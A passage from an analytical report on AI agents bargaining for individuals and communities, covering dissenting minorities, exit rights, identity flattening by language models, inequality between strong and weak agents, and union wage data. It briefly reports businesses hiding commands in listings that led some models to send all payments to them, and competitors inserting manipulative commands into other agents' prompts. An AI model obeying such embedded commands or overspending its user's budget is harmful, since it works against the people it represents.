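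Shared identity also affects who gets left out. Tremewan (2010), in *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, sorted people into groups by their taste in paintings, then had them divide money in threes by majority vote. When two came from one group and one from the other, the one from the other group earned significantly less, largely because the other two more often split everything between themselves. Shared moral views might bind people even more strongly than shared taste in paintings, which would make some coalitions more stable at the expense of outsiders.

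The players in these experiments were people, and personal agents may behave differently. An agent told to get the best terms might ignore a partner's past loyalty and leave for a slightly better offer. But the language models in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market tended to accept the first proposal they received, so agents like them might stay in a coalition because they don't look for a better offer.

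## How do dissenting minorities inside a community fare?

A group agent can bargain reliably only if its members can't easily make separate deals. This restriction is hardest on members who disagree with the majority. In community A, 15 of the 60 members want star systems settled, but the group's agent may spend the whole negotiation asking for wilderness.

### One agent, several possible instructions

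If A's agent follows its majority but has a weight of 60, one for each member, the dissenters get 40 settled systems instead of the 55 they would get with personal agents. They would get more, about 47, if they weren't counted, because A's weight would fall to 45 against B's 40.

A's agent could instead have a mandate to maximise the product of all its members' gains, which is x^45 × (100 − x)^15. Multiplying this by B's (100 − x)^40 gives the same product as for a hundred personal agents, so 45 systems stay untouched. The result is also 45 if A keeps its majority mandate but the dissenters may leave and take their weight with them.

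| What A's agent does | Product to maximise | Systems left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its majority with a weight of 60 | x^60 × (100 − x)^40 | 60 |
| Maximises the product of its members' gains | x^45 × (100 − x)^15 × (100 − x)^40 | 45 |
| Follows its majority after the 15 leave with their weight | x^45 × (100 − x)^55 | 45 |
| Follows its majority after the 15 leave without their weight | x^45 × (100 − x)^40 | 53 |
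| Bargains for its members' average gain | (25 + x/2)^60 × (100 − x)^40 | 40 |

In the last row, A's wilderness lovers end up with fewer untouched systems than personal agents would have won for them, because A's agent looks only at the average of its members' gains, not the product. If x systems stay untouched, 45 members gain x and 15 gain 100 − x, for an average of 25 + x/2. The average is therefore 25 even when settlers take everything, so the agent has less to lose from a bad deal and bargains less hard.

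These differences depend on the mandate and on whether dissenters can withdraw their weight, not on the number of agents. Sixty personal agents that had signed a contract to follow their majority would also keep 60 systems untouched, and a single agent with the product mandate keeps 45.

Philosophers disagree about whether a group may use its powers against its own members. *Group rights and shared interests* describes one view on which a group's right belongs jointly to all its members, so the group can hold it only against outsiders. Otherwise, each member would hold a right against himself or herself. If A's weight of 60 similarly belongs jointly to its 60 members, it is hard to see how the agent could use all of it against 15 of them. The majority mandate makes more sense if the weight belongs to the community as something separate from its members.

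### Why communities back their majority

If A's members voted on the mandate, the 45 wilderness lovers would choose to follow the majority, because each of them would gain 15 systems. According to *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* (Kikuchi and Koriyama, 2022), even a group that cares about all its members has a reason to choose this rule. In the paper's model, several groups with different weights vote on two options, and each group decides in advance how its members' votes will allocate its weight. Under a winner-take-all rule, all the weight goes to the option that most members prefer. Under a proportional rule, A would split its weight 45 to 15. Whatever the other groups do, a group maximises its members' expected welfare by choosing winner-take-all.

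If no group has half of the total weight, every group would be better off if they all switched together from winner-take-all to some other set of rules. For example, suppose two groups of 100 people prefer option X by 51 to 49, and a third group of 100 prefers option Y by 90 to 10. Under winner-take-all, X wins by two groups to one, although 188 of the 300 people want Y. A group that doesn't know how its members will divide on future questions would like nearly unanimous groups to have more influence than evenly split ones. No group can bring this about by changing only its own rule.

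Kikuchi and Koriyama's main example is the American presidential election, in which all but two states give all their electoral votes to the statewide winner. In 2004, only 34.1 percent of Colorado voters supported adopting a proportional rule. If there are many groups whose opinions are independent and don't favour either option in advance, every group does better when all of them use the proportional rule than when all of them use any other rule.

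Community A has 60 percent of the weight, so the result about every group losing doesn't apply to it. In a majority vote, A's agent could follow A's majority and leave all 100 systems untouched, whereas under proportional voting the settlers would win 55 to 45. A's majority would therefore gain nothing from a general switch to proportional voting. The model covers votes on two options, not bargains over shares, but A's majority has a similar incentive when it bargains, because it gets 60 untouched systems instead of 45.

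### When a personal agent is not enough

A dissenter who bargains separately may reveal their disagreement to the community. Suppose A's agent represents everyone who hasn't withdrawn, and each dissenter who withdraws moves one system from the untouched side to the settled side, however many others have withdrawn. If the community can punish each of them with a loss worth two systems, every dissenter does better by staying. All 15 might then stay, although each would be 13 systems better off, even after the punishment, if they all withdrew together.

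A group agent that collected its members' wishes privately and used the product mandate would give the dissenters the same 55 settled systems without exposing anyone. Personal agents could also hide who dissents by sending their reports to a hub that publishes only totals, but only if members can keep their instructions private. A community that suspects dissent might demand to see what each member has told their agent.

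Some projects also require dissenters to find each other. If one person in 1,000 shares a dissenter's view, an agent that contacts 100 people at random has less than a 10 percent chance of finding an ally. The models in Bansal and colleagues' market contacted only a few businesses, so they would probably do worse. People who fear punishment may also hide their views from a stranger's agent. A group agent that already knows what its members want could introduce dissenters to each other, and so could a confidential register for personal agents.

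Dissenters may also need their community's help on questions where they agree with it. For example, all 60 members of A might live in 20 home systems that B's members would like to mine. If 60 people can guard these systems without any agreement but 45 can't, the dissenters would risk their homes by leaving the bloc to get more systems settled elsewhere. They would be safer if they could leave only on the question of wilderness, but A's majority has a reason to refuse, because all-or-nothing membership keeps the dissenters' weight in the bloc as long as they need its protection.

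### Buying what others value little

Personal agents help dissenters most when they care intensely about something that matters less to the majority. Suppose each of the 100 people owns one system, and five of the systems owned by A's wilderness lovers contain rare metals. The dissenters value each of these five as much as three ordinary systems, while the wilderness lovers value all systems equally. The dissenters' agents can offer ten ordinary systems for the five. Measured in ordinary systems, the dissenters would give up 10 and receive what they value at 15, while the wilderness lovers would give up what they value at 5 and receive 10.

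If one agent controlled all of A's systems and followed its majority, it would leave every system untouched, and the dissenters would have nothing to trade for the five they wanted. The swap did not require B's consent, though, and it leaves B's settlers worse off. The wilderness lovers leave all ten of their new systems untouched, so five fewer systems are open to settlement in total.

Vote trading can hurt bystanders enough to make it harmful overall. Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2014), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, studied five people who choose between two options by majority vote. Three want one option and two want the other, but nobody knows how strongly the others feel. Before the vote, they can buy and sell votes.

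When each person trades alone, the theory predicts that only the member of each side with the strongest preference tries to buy a majority of votes, while everyone else sells. The minority wins 52.5 percent of the time, although it has more at stake in total only 22.5 percent of the time. A successful buyer pays the people who sell but ignores the losses of others on the opposing side. On average, the group achieves 84 percent of the greatest possible total benefit, compared with 95 percent without trading.

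Casella and colleagues also let a leader trade for each side. The majority's leader sells only for more than victory is worth to that side, and this value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A bid of b therefore succeeds with probability b. If victory is worth v to the minority, its leader maximises

(v − b) × b,

which gives a bid of v/2. The minority wins only when it has at least twice as much at stake as the majority. This happens 25 percent of the time, although it would be efficient 50 percent of the time. Trade through leaders still achieves 94 percent of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 75 percent without trade. (The efficient figures differ because the leaders' version gives both sides the same range of values regardless of their size.)

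Laboratory sessions with students at two American universities supported these predictions. Trade between the leaders of unequal groups raised total payoffs in every session, while individual trade always lowered them.

An intense minority therefore has good reason to prefer personal agents, but other people may have good reason to object. The comparison with A's dissenters is imperfect, because the minority in the experiment is a rival group with its own leader. Casella and colleagues also assume that leaders know and care how much is at stake for each member. A's dissenters have no such leader under the majority mandate.

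### Is it enough that members can leave?

Political philosophers have long debated the position of dissenters like A's. In *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994), the legal philosopher Leslie Green wrote about minorities within minority groups. In *Rights of Exit* (1998), Green observes that churches, universities and families impose rules on their members that would be unjust if a state imposed them on its citizens. Members who complain might be told to "love it or leave it".

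In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin sees a tension between equality for women and efforts to preserve disadvantaged cultures. Many of the groups that claim special rights give men power over women, so a policy that protects the group may also protect that power. She wants liberal states to enforce women's rights against such groups, preferably through education but with punishment where necessary. According to the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, she also believes that many cultures keep women subordinate through practices too subtle for the law to catch.

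In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), Chandran Kukathas agrees with Okin that feminism conflicts with tolerating illiberal cultures, but he sides with toleration. In his view, a group has authority over its members only as long as they accept it, and they must always be free to leave. He also thinks the state shouldn't give the group special rights or money, or try to reform it.

Okin objects that leaving groups alone keeps their elites in power. She also argues that women who have learned from birth to see themselves as inferior may accept a practice without really consenting to it, and that a family can put enormous pressure on a daughter in private, even if a court would later annul a forced marriage.

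Kukathas concedes that elites will usually dominate and that many people comply because of how they grew up. But he argues that these elites are better placed than weaker members to capture any higher authority that might correct them. He also thinks that dismissing women's stated preferences as inauthentic would deny women a voice. As a warning about state power, he describes how Australian governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families, supposedly for the children's benefit, a practice that began to end in the 1970s.

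His argument also applies to the mandates of group agents. A regulator could require A's agent to use the product mandate, but A's leaders would probably have more influence over that regulator than 15 dissenters would. A right to leave with one's weight needs less supervision, because the dissenters can use it themselves. It would also help dissenters who stay, because the majority gains 15 systems by keeping their weight and so would have a reason to offer them something on other questions.

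How much the right to leave protects dissenters depends on what they lose by leaving. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, explains that Kukathas sets a very low standard, requiring only that members can leave without losing their lives and that a wider society is open to them. The political theorists Jeff Spinner-Halev and William Galston ask for more. Spinner-Halev would require freedom from physical abuse, decent health care and a basic education. Galston would also have children learn enough about other ways of life to evaluate them.

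The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar objects that an exit right makes a woman responsible for finding the resources to leave "her whole world behind". Zucker notes that she may lose her property, custody of her children and contact with her family. Shachar also criticises Okin for portraying women who stay as victims without agency, when some of them value their culture. An exit right protects these women poorly, because it makes them choose between obeying every rule and losing their whole community.

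Sometimes the law itself leaves departing members with nothing. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Canadian case that Green cites, former members of a Hutterite colony, a Christian community that holds its property in common, could not claim a share of it after the colony expelled them. A's dissenters would be in a similar position if they could leave but A kept their weight. A's agent would still bargain with a weight of 60, and the dissenters would have none.

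### What a cheap personal agent changes

Zucker proposes a right of "gradational exit", which would let people withdraw from one practice or tradition without leaving their community. Personal agents would suit this well. A's dissenters could let A's agent negotiate to protect their homes while their own agents bargained over wilderness. Few people today have time to arrange separate representation on every question where they disagree with their community, but an agent could do this for pennies.

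An agent could also help someone prepare to leave the community before anyone else knew, by explaining the law, finding housing and looking for another community that would accept them. That would provide some of the knowledge that Spinner-Halev and Galston think people need. But an agent can't make relatives stay in touch or guarantee that a court will grant custody. If it cuts the cost of legal paperwork from $5,000 to $5, a mother who would lose her children still has almost the same reason to stay. Yet her community might claim that she must be content because leaving has become so easy.

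Okin's concern about upbringing applies to personal agents too. If a woman tells her agent that her husband's wishes should always come first, an agent aligned to her values will put them first when it bargains. An agent that ignored her instructions would face Kukathas's objection that it denied her a voice. Her agent could ask her questions in private and tell her about alternatives, but it would still have to decide how hard to press her. A family that controlled her phone could also read those conversations or change the agent's instructions.

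Governments can also make leaving harder. Under a Canadian law of 1869, a woman lost her Indian status, the legal recognition of Indigenous people, if she married a man without that status. She could lose treaty rights, inheritance rights and permission to live on reserve land. The rule remained until 1985. Zucker argues from this history that the state is partly responsible for the position of women inside minority communities and should remove the obstacles it helped create. A state that registered value communities and assigned weights to their agents would also have to decide who belongs to each community and what happens to a member's weight when they leave.

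### Do language models notice dissent?

Even a fair mandate fails if the agent doesn't detect that some members disagree. An agent built on a language model might infer what members want from the group they belong to. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested how well models imitate people when given only their identity. They collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. They then told four models to answer from the perspective of each identity and sampled 100 answers per question.

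The models' answers varied less than the human participants' on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers to a question into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. For example, answers the models generated as non-binary people often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while real participants gave more varied accounts, including one from a person who used both "he" and "they".

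Wang and colleagues trace this flattening to training, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely text and so discourages it from producing the full range of plausible answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as the human ones.

Models sometimes also described a group as outsiders see it. When GPT-4 discussed immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, its response focused on being unable to see crowds at the border. Online text rarely identifies its writer, so a model learns about a group partly from what outsiders write about it. In the same way, an agent for A might present B's idea of what wilderness lovers believe.

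Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023, so their results don't measure how much newer models flatten groups. They expect the problem to persist in models that learn mainly by predicting online text, but make no claim about models trained in other ways. They also tested models given short descriptions of identities, not agents that had learned from one person's conversations.

Flattening would be especially harmful in a group agent that guessed its members' wishes. Suppose A's agent has the product mandate but estimates that only 3 of its 60 members want settlement, when 15 do. It would bring x^57 × (100 − x)^3 to the negotiation, and 57 systems would stay untouched instead of 45. The dissenters would lose most of what the mandate was supposed to give them, and they might never find out why. The agent could avoid this by asking every member and adding up the answers.

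Personal agents could make a similar mistake if they knew little about the people they represent and filled the gaps with what is typical of the community. If 5 of the 15 dissenters had agents that assumed they wanted wilderness, 50 systems would stay untouched. Such errors don't cancel out, because the same assumption is right for the 45 wilderness lovers. But a dissenter can ask a personal agent what it plans to request and correct it, which is much harder with a group agent that reports only a total.

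## Do people with weaker agents get worse deals?

A personal agent may bargain badly even with a perfect model of what its user wants. If some people have much better negotiators than others, making bargaining easier could move money towards whoever can afford the best AI. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) uses its title term for the differences in power, opportunity and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to agents, or agents of unequal ability.

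### A market with two kinds of agent

*Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Claude's developer, Anthropic, tested this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees again.

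Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed, or which market was the real one. The real one was an all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then met to exchange the goods.

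In the mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Anthropic also compared prices for the same items across all four markets. On average, Opus agents sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less. If the models were equally good, chance would produce gaps this large about 3 percent of the time for sellers and 1.5 percent for buyers. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

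Relative to the average item price of $20.05, a better model was worth about 13 percent to a seller and 12 percent to a buyer. The differences are larger relative to the median price of $12, but the average price is a fairer comparison because a few expensive items pull up the average gap.

The participants barely noticed the difference between the models. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. But the sample was too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus.

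Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. They weren't significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

The participants were Anthropic volunteers who mostly traded small goods with colleagues, and each deal involved only two people. The agents also chose their own trading partners, so Anthropic warns that its price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Opus 4.5 was no longer Anthropic's leading model when the company published the results in April 2026.

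### Larger sums and newer models

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each of nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent knew only the retail price and its own budget. To measure how much users lose by having a weaker agent, the researchers compared three weaker models with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, in 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal. The table compares the prices each weaker model got against DeepSeek-R1 with the price when both sides used DeepSeek-R1.

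| Weaker model | Extra paid as buyer | Revenue lost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.09% | 14.13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.09% | 7.62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.10% | 6.94% |

The average price in these cases was about $1.4 million, so real estate probably dominates the percentages.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. If this holds elsewhere, a shopper would gain little from upgrading their own agent when the shop has a strong one.

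Weaker agents also broke their users' spending limits more often. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.76 percent of cases, compared with 1.69 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Models mostly overspent when the budget was low. But when the budget was generous, agents tended to accept the first affordable price, and their average discount was up to nine points smaller. A rich user whose agent can see their bank balance might therefore pay more than a poorer user.

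Bansal and colleagues tested how easily a business could trick a customer's agent, though they didn't pair strong agents with weak ones. Some businesses advertised fake awards or invented reviews, and others hid commands to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that had hidden the commands. Yet one of those small models, GPT-OSS-20b, got better results than GPT-4o for customers in the restaurant market when businesses were honest, so an agent that can find a good deal may still fail to spot a dishonest one.

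Newer models still differ in how well they negotiate. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year and negotiated with suppliers. Scores ranged from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7, where an agent that accepted the opening quote would score 0.50. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the type of supplier. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the choice of model explained two to eight times as much of the variation as the type of opponent. Both tests used standard simulated opponents, so they don't show how much a weak agent would lose to a strong one.

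The worst deals may matter more than the average ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models in supply-chain bargaining with private information. The weakest models were about ten times as likely as the better ones to accept a deal that left their principal worse off than no deal would have. According to the paper, the exact rates and rankings are specific to the models tested, but weaker models in general are likely to account for most of the harmful deals.

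### How small gaps add up

Personal agents could handle a large part of someone's finances. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests them on 18 kinds of everyday negotiation, such as rent, salaries, medical bills and refunds. In 13 of these, the other party is an institution. An insurer negotiates similar claims thousands of times, so it can spread the cost of an excellent agent over all of them, while each customer has to pay for their own agent.

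Suppose a weaker agent loses its user an average of g per deal, and luck shifts each result with a standard deviation of s. After n independent deals, the expected loss is n × g, but luck typically shifts the total by only s × √n, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. With g = $2.50, about the size of the gaps in Project Deal, and s = $10, the totals are as follows.

| Deals | Expected loss from the weaker agent | Typical effect of luck |
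|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $10 |
| 16 | $40 | $40 |
| 100 | $250 | $100 |
| 1,000 | $2,500 | $316 |

Luck hides the gap in any single deal, but after 1,000 deals almost everyone with the weaker agent is behind.

Some losses also compound. If one worker's agent negotiates a 2 percent raise every year and another's gets 2.5 percent, the second worker earns about 16 percent more after 30 years and can afford a better agent still. Workers sell their labor, and in Zhu and colleagues' simulation, sellers with weak agents lost more than buyers with weak agents, though the simulation's percentages may not carry over to wages.

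Every dollar that a weaker agent loses on price goes to the other side. Two neighbours with equally weak agents would therefore lose nothing to each other on average. Zhu and colleagues worry more about consumers whose agents use small models on their phones to buy from merchants with large models in the cloud.

### Why the losers might not switch

Krier expects competition to protect users, because "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned" when switching is very easy. Competition may protect users from agents that cheat them, but a loyal agent can still bargain badly, and its user has no way to see the price a better agent would have got.

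Trying out two agents wouldn't help much either. With the figures above, the difference between their average results has a standard error of

s × √(2/n),

where n is the number of deals with each agent. The user would need about 128 deals with each before the $2.50 gap was twice the standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. Real purchases also differ far more from one another than this calculation assumes. The rate at which an agent closes deals is no guide, because every model in *E-Commerce Bench* closed at least 96 percent of the honest negotiations it finished.

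Many people pooling their records could detect a gap between agents much faster than one person could. Anthropic detected one by comparing 782 sales, and a consumer association could do the same with its members' records without anyone giving up their personal agent. Shahidi and colleagues expect that users, before adopting an agent, will rely on reviews, benchmarks and other agents that test it. They also expect people to worry that providers will game the benchmarks.

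But people who know their agent is weak may not be able to afford a better one. Shahidi and colleagues describe two ways the market could develop. If extra quality soon stops making much difference, providers could offer good agents for free and earn money from advertising, as search engines do. If results keep improving with computing power, providers could charge a lot for important negotiations. They might also offer a slow agent for free and a better one for a fee.

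### Vouchers and guaranteed agents

Krier is optimistic that good agents will become cheap, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He suggests that until then, governments or charities pay for baseline agents, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. He also proposes agent vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, so that people could choose their own provider.

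Guaranteeing everyone a baseline agent could prevent many of the worst results. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, moving from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 14-billion one, which is still small, cut the buyer's overpayment from 2.09 to 1.10 percent and the share of over-budget deals from 11.76 to 4.78 percent.

A good baseline agent might not need a huge model. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to bargain. Against a stubborn simulated seller, it closed 40 percent of deals, while GPT-5.4 closed less than 7 percent. It also scored higher on a measure that counts savings as well as deals, so it didn't succeed just by giving in on price. A government could perhaps offer such an agent to everyone, although sellers could train specialised agents too.

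Vouchers would do less to equalize how the two sides divide a fixed gain, because that depends on how skilled each agent is relative to the other. If everyone gets a better agent and rich people then buy even better ones, the gap may stay the same. But an agent that finds a mutually beneficial swap is useful however good the other side's agent is. Vouchers are therefore more likely to help people find good deals and avoid terrible ones than to win them an equal share.

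Krier would give generous credits for democratic decisions, healthcare and education, and none for parking disputes. These credits would not cover ordinary sales, where the experiments found gaps. His other proposal, a basic amount of computing power for everyone to use as they like, would. Under either proposal, people would also need help choosing an agent. Participants in Project Deal couldn't tell Opus from Haiku by their results, so people might easily pick a bad agent unless someone published reliable tests.

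Another possibility is to restrict agents to dealing with agents of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions proposals for credentials that would make this possible, but says an easy solution is unlikely. The rule could protect neighbours who trade with each other. It would help a tenant whose landlord has a strong agent much less, because the tenant needs a deal with that landlord.

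### The same model for everyone

Giving everyone the same model would remove differences between models, as it did in Anthropic's two all-Opus markets, but everyone would then depend on one provider, and people would still differ in how well they used the model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found large differences in "machine fluency", their term for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own goals. People's gender and personality helped predict their agents' results, even though the agents had no information about either. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), results in that experiment varied more between agents than between people who negotiated for themselves.

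This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where instructions made little difference, possibly because participants in Imas and colleagues' experiment wrote their own instructions, while Anthropic had Claude interview everyone and turned the answers into instructions. The interviews may have removed much of the advantage of skill at writing prompts. Anthropic also looked only at whether people asked for aggressive bargaining, which is a small part of what instructions can contain. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition with about 120,000 negotiations between agents, in which participants repeatedly refined their prompts. Some gained an advantage by having their agent reason step by step or by inserting commands meant to manipulate the other agent.

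A common model would therefore work better with a good interview for every user and protection against such commands. Everyone would also need equal computing power, or rich people could pay to run the same model for longer.

### One strong agent for a whole community

People could instead pool their money for a group agent. Suppose a strong agent costs $500 and gets its user $1,000 a year more than a free one would. In community A, 15 of the 60 members can afford it, and in community B, 30 of the 40 can. Everyone else has $50 to spend. If people buy separately, the average gain per member before costs is $250 in A and $750 in B.

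Suppose a strong group agent that does the same work for a whole community costs $12,000. B's ten poorer members can pay $50 each, which leaves about $383 for each of the 30 richer members. That is less than the $500 they would each pay for their own agent, so they have a selfish reason to include their poorer neighbours. In A, the 45 poorer members can raise only $2,250, and the richer members would have to pay $650 each. The richer members therefore do better with separate agents, and the poorer members keep their free ones.

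| | A's average gain | B's average gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys separately | $250 | $750 | $500 |
| Group agents available at $12,000 | $250 | $1,000 | $750 |
| Group agents available at $9,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

At a price of $12,000 for a group agent, pooling removes the gap between rich and poor inside B, much as unions often narrow pay differences among their members. But it also widens the gap between B and A. At $9,000, A's richer members would pay $450 each, so A would buy a group agent too and both gaps would disappear.

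If the price of a group agent is fixed, poor people can afford one by pooling their money. A community of 600 could buy the $12,000 agent for $20 each. But if a group agent keeps getting better with more computing power, a rich community can always outspend a poor one of the same size.

A government could spend less on vouchers if people could pool them. To buy each of A's 45 poorer members a strong personal agent, it would have to add $450 per person, or $20,250. Giving each of them a $60 voucher toward a group agent would cost $2,700. The poorer members could then put in $110 each and the richer ones $470, which would be enough to buy the group agent. This works only if A's members want the same things from the agent. The 15 who dissent on wilderness might not want a stronger agent that bargains against them.

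A single agent also concentrates the risk. If each agent has a 1 percent chance each year of accepting a terrible deal, a group of 60 people with personal agents may see one or two members harmed in a bad year. With one group agent, nobody is harmed in most years, but a single mistake harms all 60. A poor community with a weak group agent would be especially exposed.

In the negotiation over 100 star systems, 60 stay untouched and 40 are settled if A's and B's group agents are equally skilled and have one vote per member. If B's better agent has the same effect as a 50 percent higher bargaining weight, the two sides are equally strong and only 50 systems stay untouched.

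B gains these ten systems only if the agents haggle. If both agents report their members' gains to a hub that picks the outcome with the largest product of those gains, B's agent can't win more by being persuasive. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that agents designed to serve their own users can leave everyone worse off, and that mediators could change the agents' incentives. But even with a hub, a more capable agent may be better at misreporting what its members want.

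## What does wage bargaining show about the spread of outcomes?

People have only begun to let AI agents negotiate for them, but workers have long bargained over pay individually and through unions, and economists have spent decades measuring who gains from each. A union in the United States or Canada is quite similar to a group agent because, if most employees in a bargaining unit choose it, it represents everyone in the unit, including people who don't join.

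A union can change its members' average pay, the spread of pay among them, and the gap between members and outsiders. Suppose three of six workers form a union.

| | Members' pay | Outsiders' pay | Variance across all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No union | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30 | 66.7 |
| Union adds 4 to each member's pay | 14, 24, 34 | 10, 20, 30 | 70.7 |
| Union raises the average by 4 and narrows pay | 20, 24, 28 | 10, 20, 30 | 42.7 |

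The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a higher number means more inequality. In both union cases, members earn 4 more than outsiders on average, which adds 4 to the variance. But in the last row, the narrower spread among members lowers the variance by 28, and the best-paid member loses 2.

According to *Unions and Wage Inequality* (Card, Lemieux and Riddell, 2018), most economists before the 1980s thought unions increased inequality by creating a gap between union and non-union pay. In 1980, the economist Richard Freeman argued that unions also narrowed pay differences among their members, and that this could more than offset the effect of the gap.

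### What unions did to American incomes

The main official survey of American workers had no question about union membership until 1973, when unions were already in decline. Farber, Herbst and colleagues extended the data back to 1936 in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), using more than 500 older surveys, mostly Gallup opinion polls, with about 980,000 responses. They compared the incomes of union households with those of other households of similar age, race, education and location.

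Union households had incomes about 10 to 20 percent higher than non-union households throughout the period. This advantage shrank by roughly four percentage points with each extra year of education. Incomes also varied less among union households. The variance that education and other measured differences didn't explain was often less than half of that among non-union households.

The pay gap between union members and other workers made the country more or less equal depending on who the members were. Around 1960, each additional year of education made a person about five percentage points less likely to live in a union household, so the higher pay went largely to people who would otherwise have earned less than average. By about 2000, this link had disappeared. Farber and colleagues estimate that unions account for about a quarter of the fall in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of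 income inequality, between 1936 and 1968, and about a tenth of its rise between 1968 and 2014.

These estimates assume that unions affect only their members' incomes. But unions might also raise nonmembers' pay, if employers pay more to keep a union out, or lower it, if workers who can't get union jobs compete for other jobs. Farber and colleagues therefore also compared whole states over time, and found that changes in union membership accounted for 14 to 17 percent of the earlier fall in inequality and 12 to 15 percent of the later rise. Comparing national totals gave 35 and 21 percent, which they treat as upper bounds. The results of every method suggest that unions reduced inequality, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

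Card, Lemieux and Riddell (2003) compared the United States, Britain and Canada in *Unionization and Wage Inequality* and found that unions reduced wage inequality among men but had little effect among women. One reason was that women's union jobs, such as teaching and nursing, already paid relatively well. Their 2018 study looks at public and private employers separately in the United States and Canada, and the difference between men and women disappears. Unions reduce wage inequality much more in the public sector than in the private sector. Across each economy as a whole, they estimate that unions now reduce wage inequality by less than 10 percent.

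Elsewhere, the distinction between members and outsiders can matter much less. In France, only 8 percent of workers belonged to a union in 2010, but collective agreements covered 98 percent. *Collective Bargaining, Unions, and the Wage Structure* (2025), a review that includes new estimates for 18 advanced economies, describes large differences of this kind between countries.

### Why unions narrow pay

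The simplest way to narrow pay differences is a standard rate, which sets one wage for a job regardless of who does it. Two warehouse workers in the same job then earn equal pay even if one is faster, and neither can get more by arguing for it.

A majority of members may also prefer a narrower spread of pay. Suppose five workers would earn 10, 12, 14, 20 and 34 if they bargained separately. Their average is 18, so three of the five would vote for equal pay even if the union couldn't raise the total. As in this example, a few high earners often lift the average above what the middle person gets.

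Another reason is insurance. Consider a young worker who has an equal chance of ending up with a wage of 16 or 64, and whose utility is the square root of the wage. The expected utility is

(√16 + √64)/2 = 6,

which is the same as the utility of a certain wage of 36. This worker would accept a guaranteed 38 even though the gamble pays 40 on average. A union can offer a similar guarantee by narrowing pay, but workers who already know that they will earn 64 have no reason to buy it.

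### People who join are different

Even without a union, union members might have earned more than other workers or had more equal pay. Farber and colleagues describe how selection could make their pay more equal. Unions raise pay most for people with few qualifications, so many of them want union jobs, and employers can choose the most able. Highly skilled people gain less from a union and often look for work elsewhere. The union workforce therefore comes mostly from the middle of the skill range, and its pay would look more equal even if the union did nothing to narrow pay differences.

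One way to deal with this is to compare people with similar measured skills. To estimate what pay would look like without unions, Card and colleagues give extra weight to non-union workers in heavily unionised skill groups. If a fraction U of a group is in unions, each non-union worker in it gets a weight of

1/(1 − U).

For example, if unions cover 75 percent of a group, each nonunion worker counts four times. This method is least reliable where unions are strongest, because a few unusual workers then have to represent everyone else.

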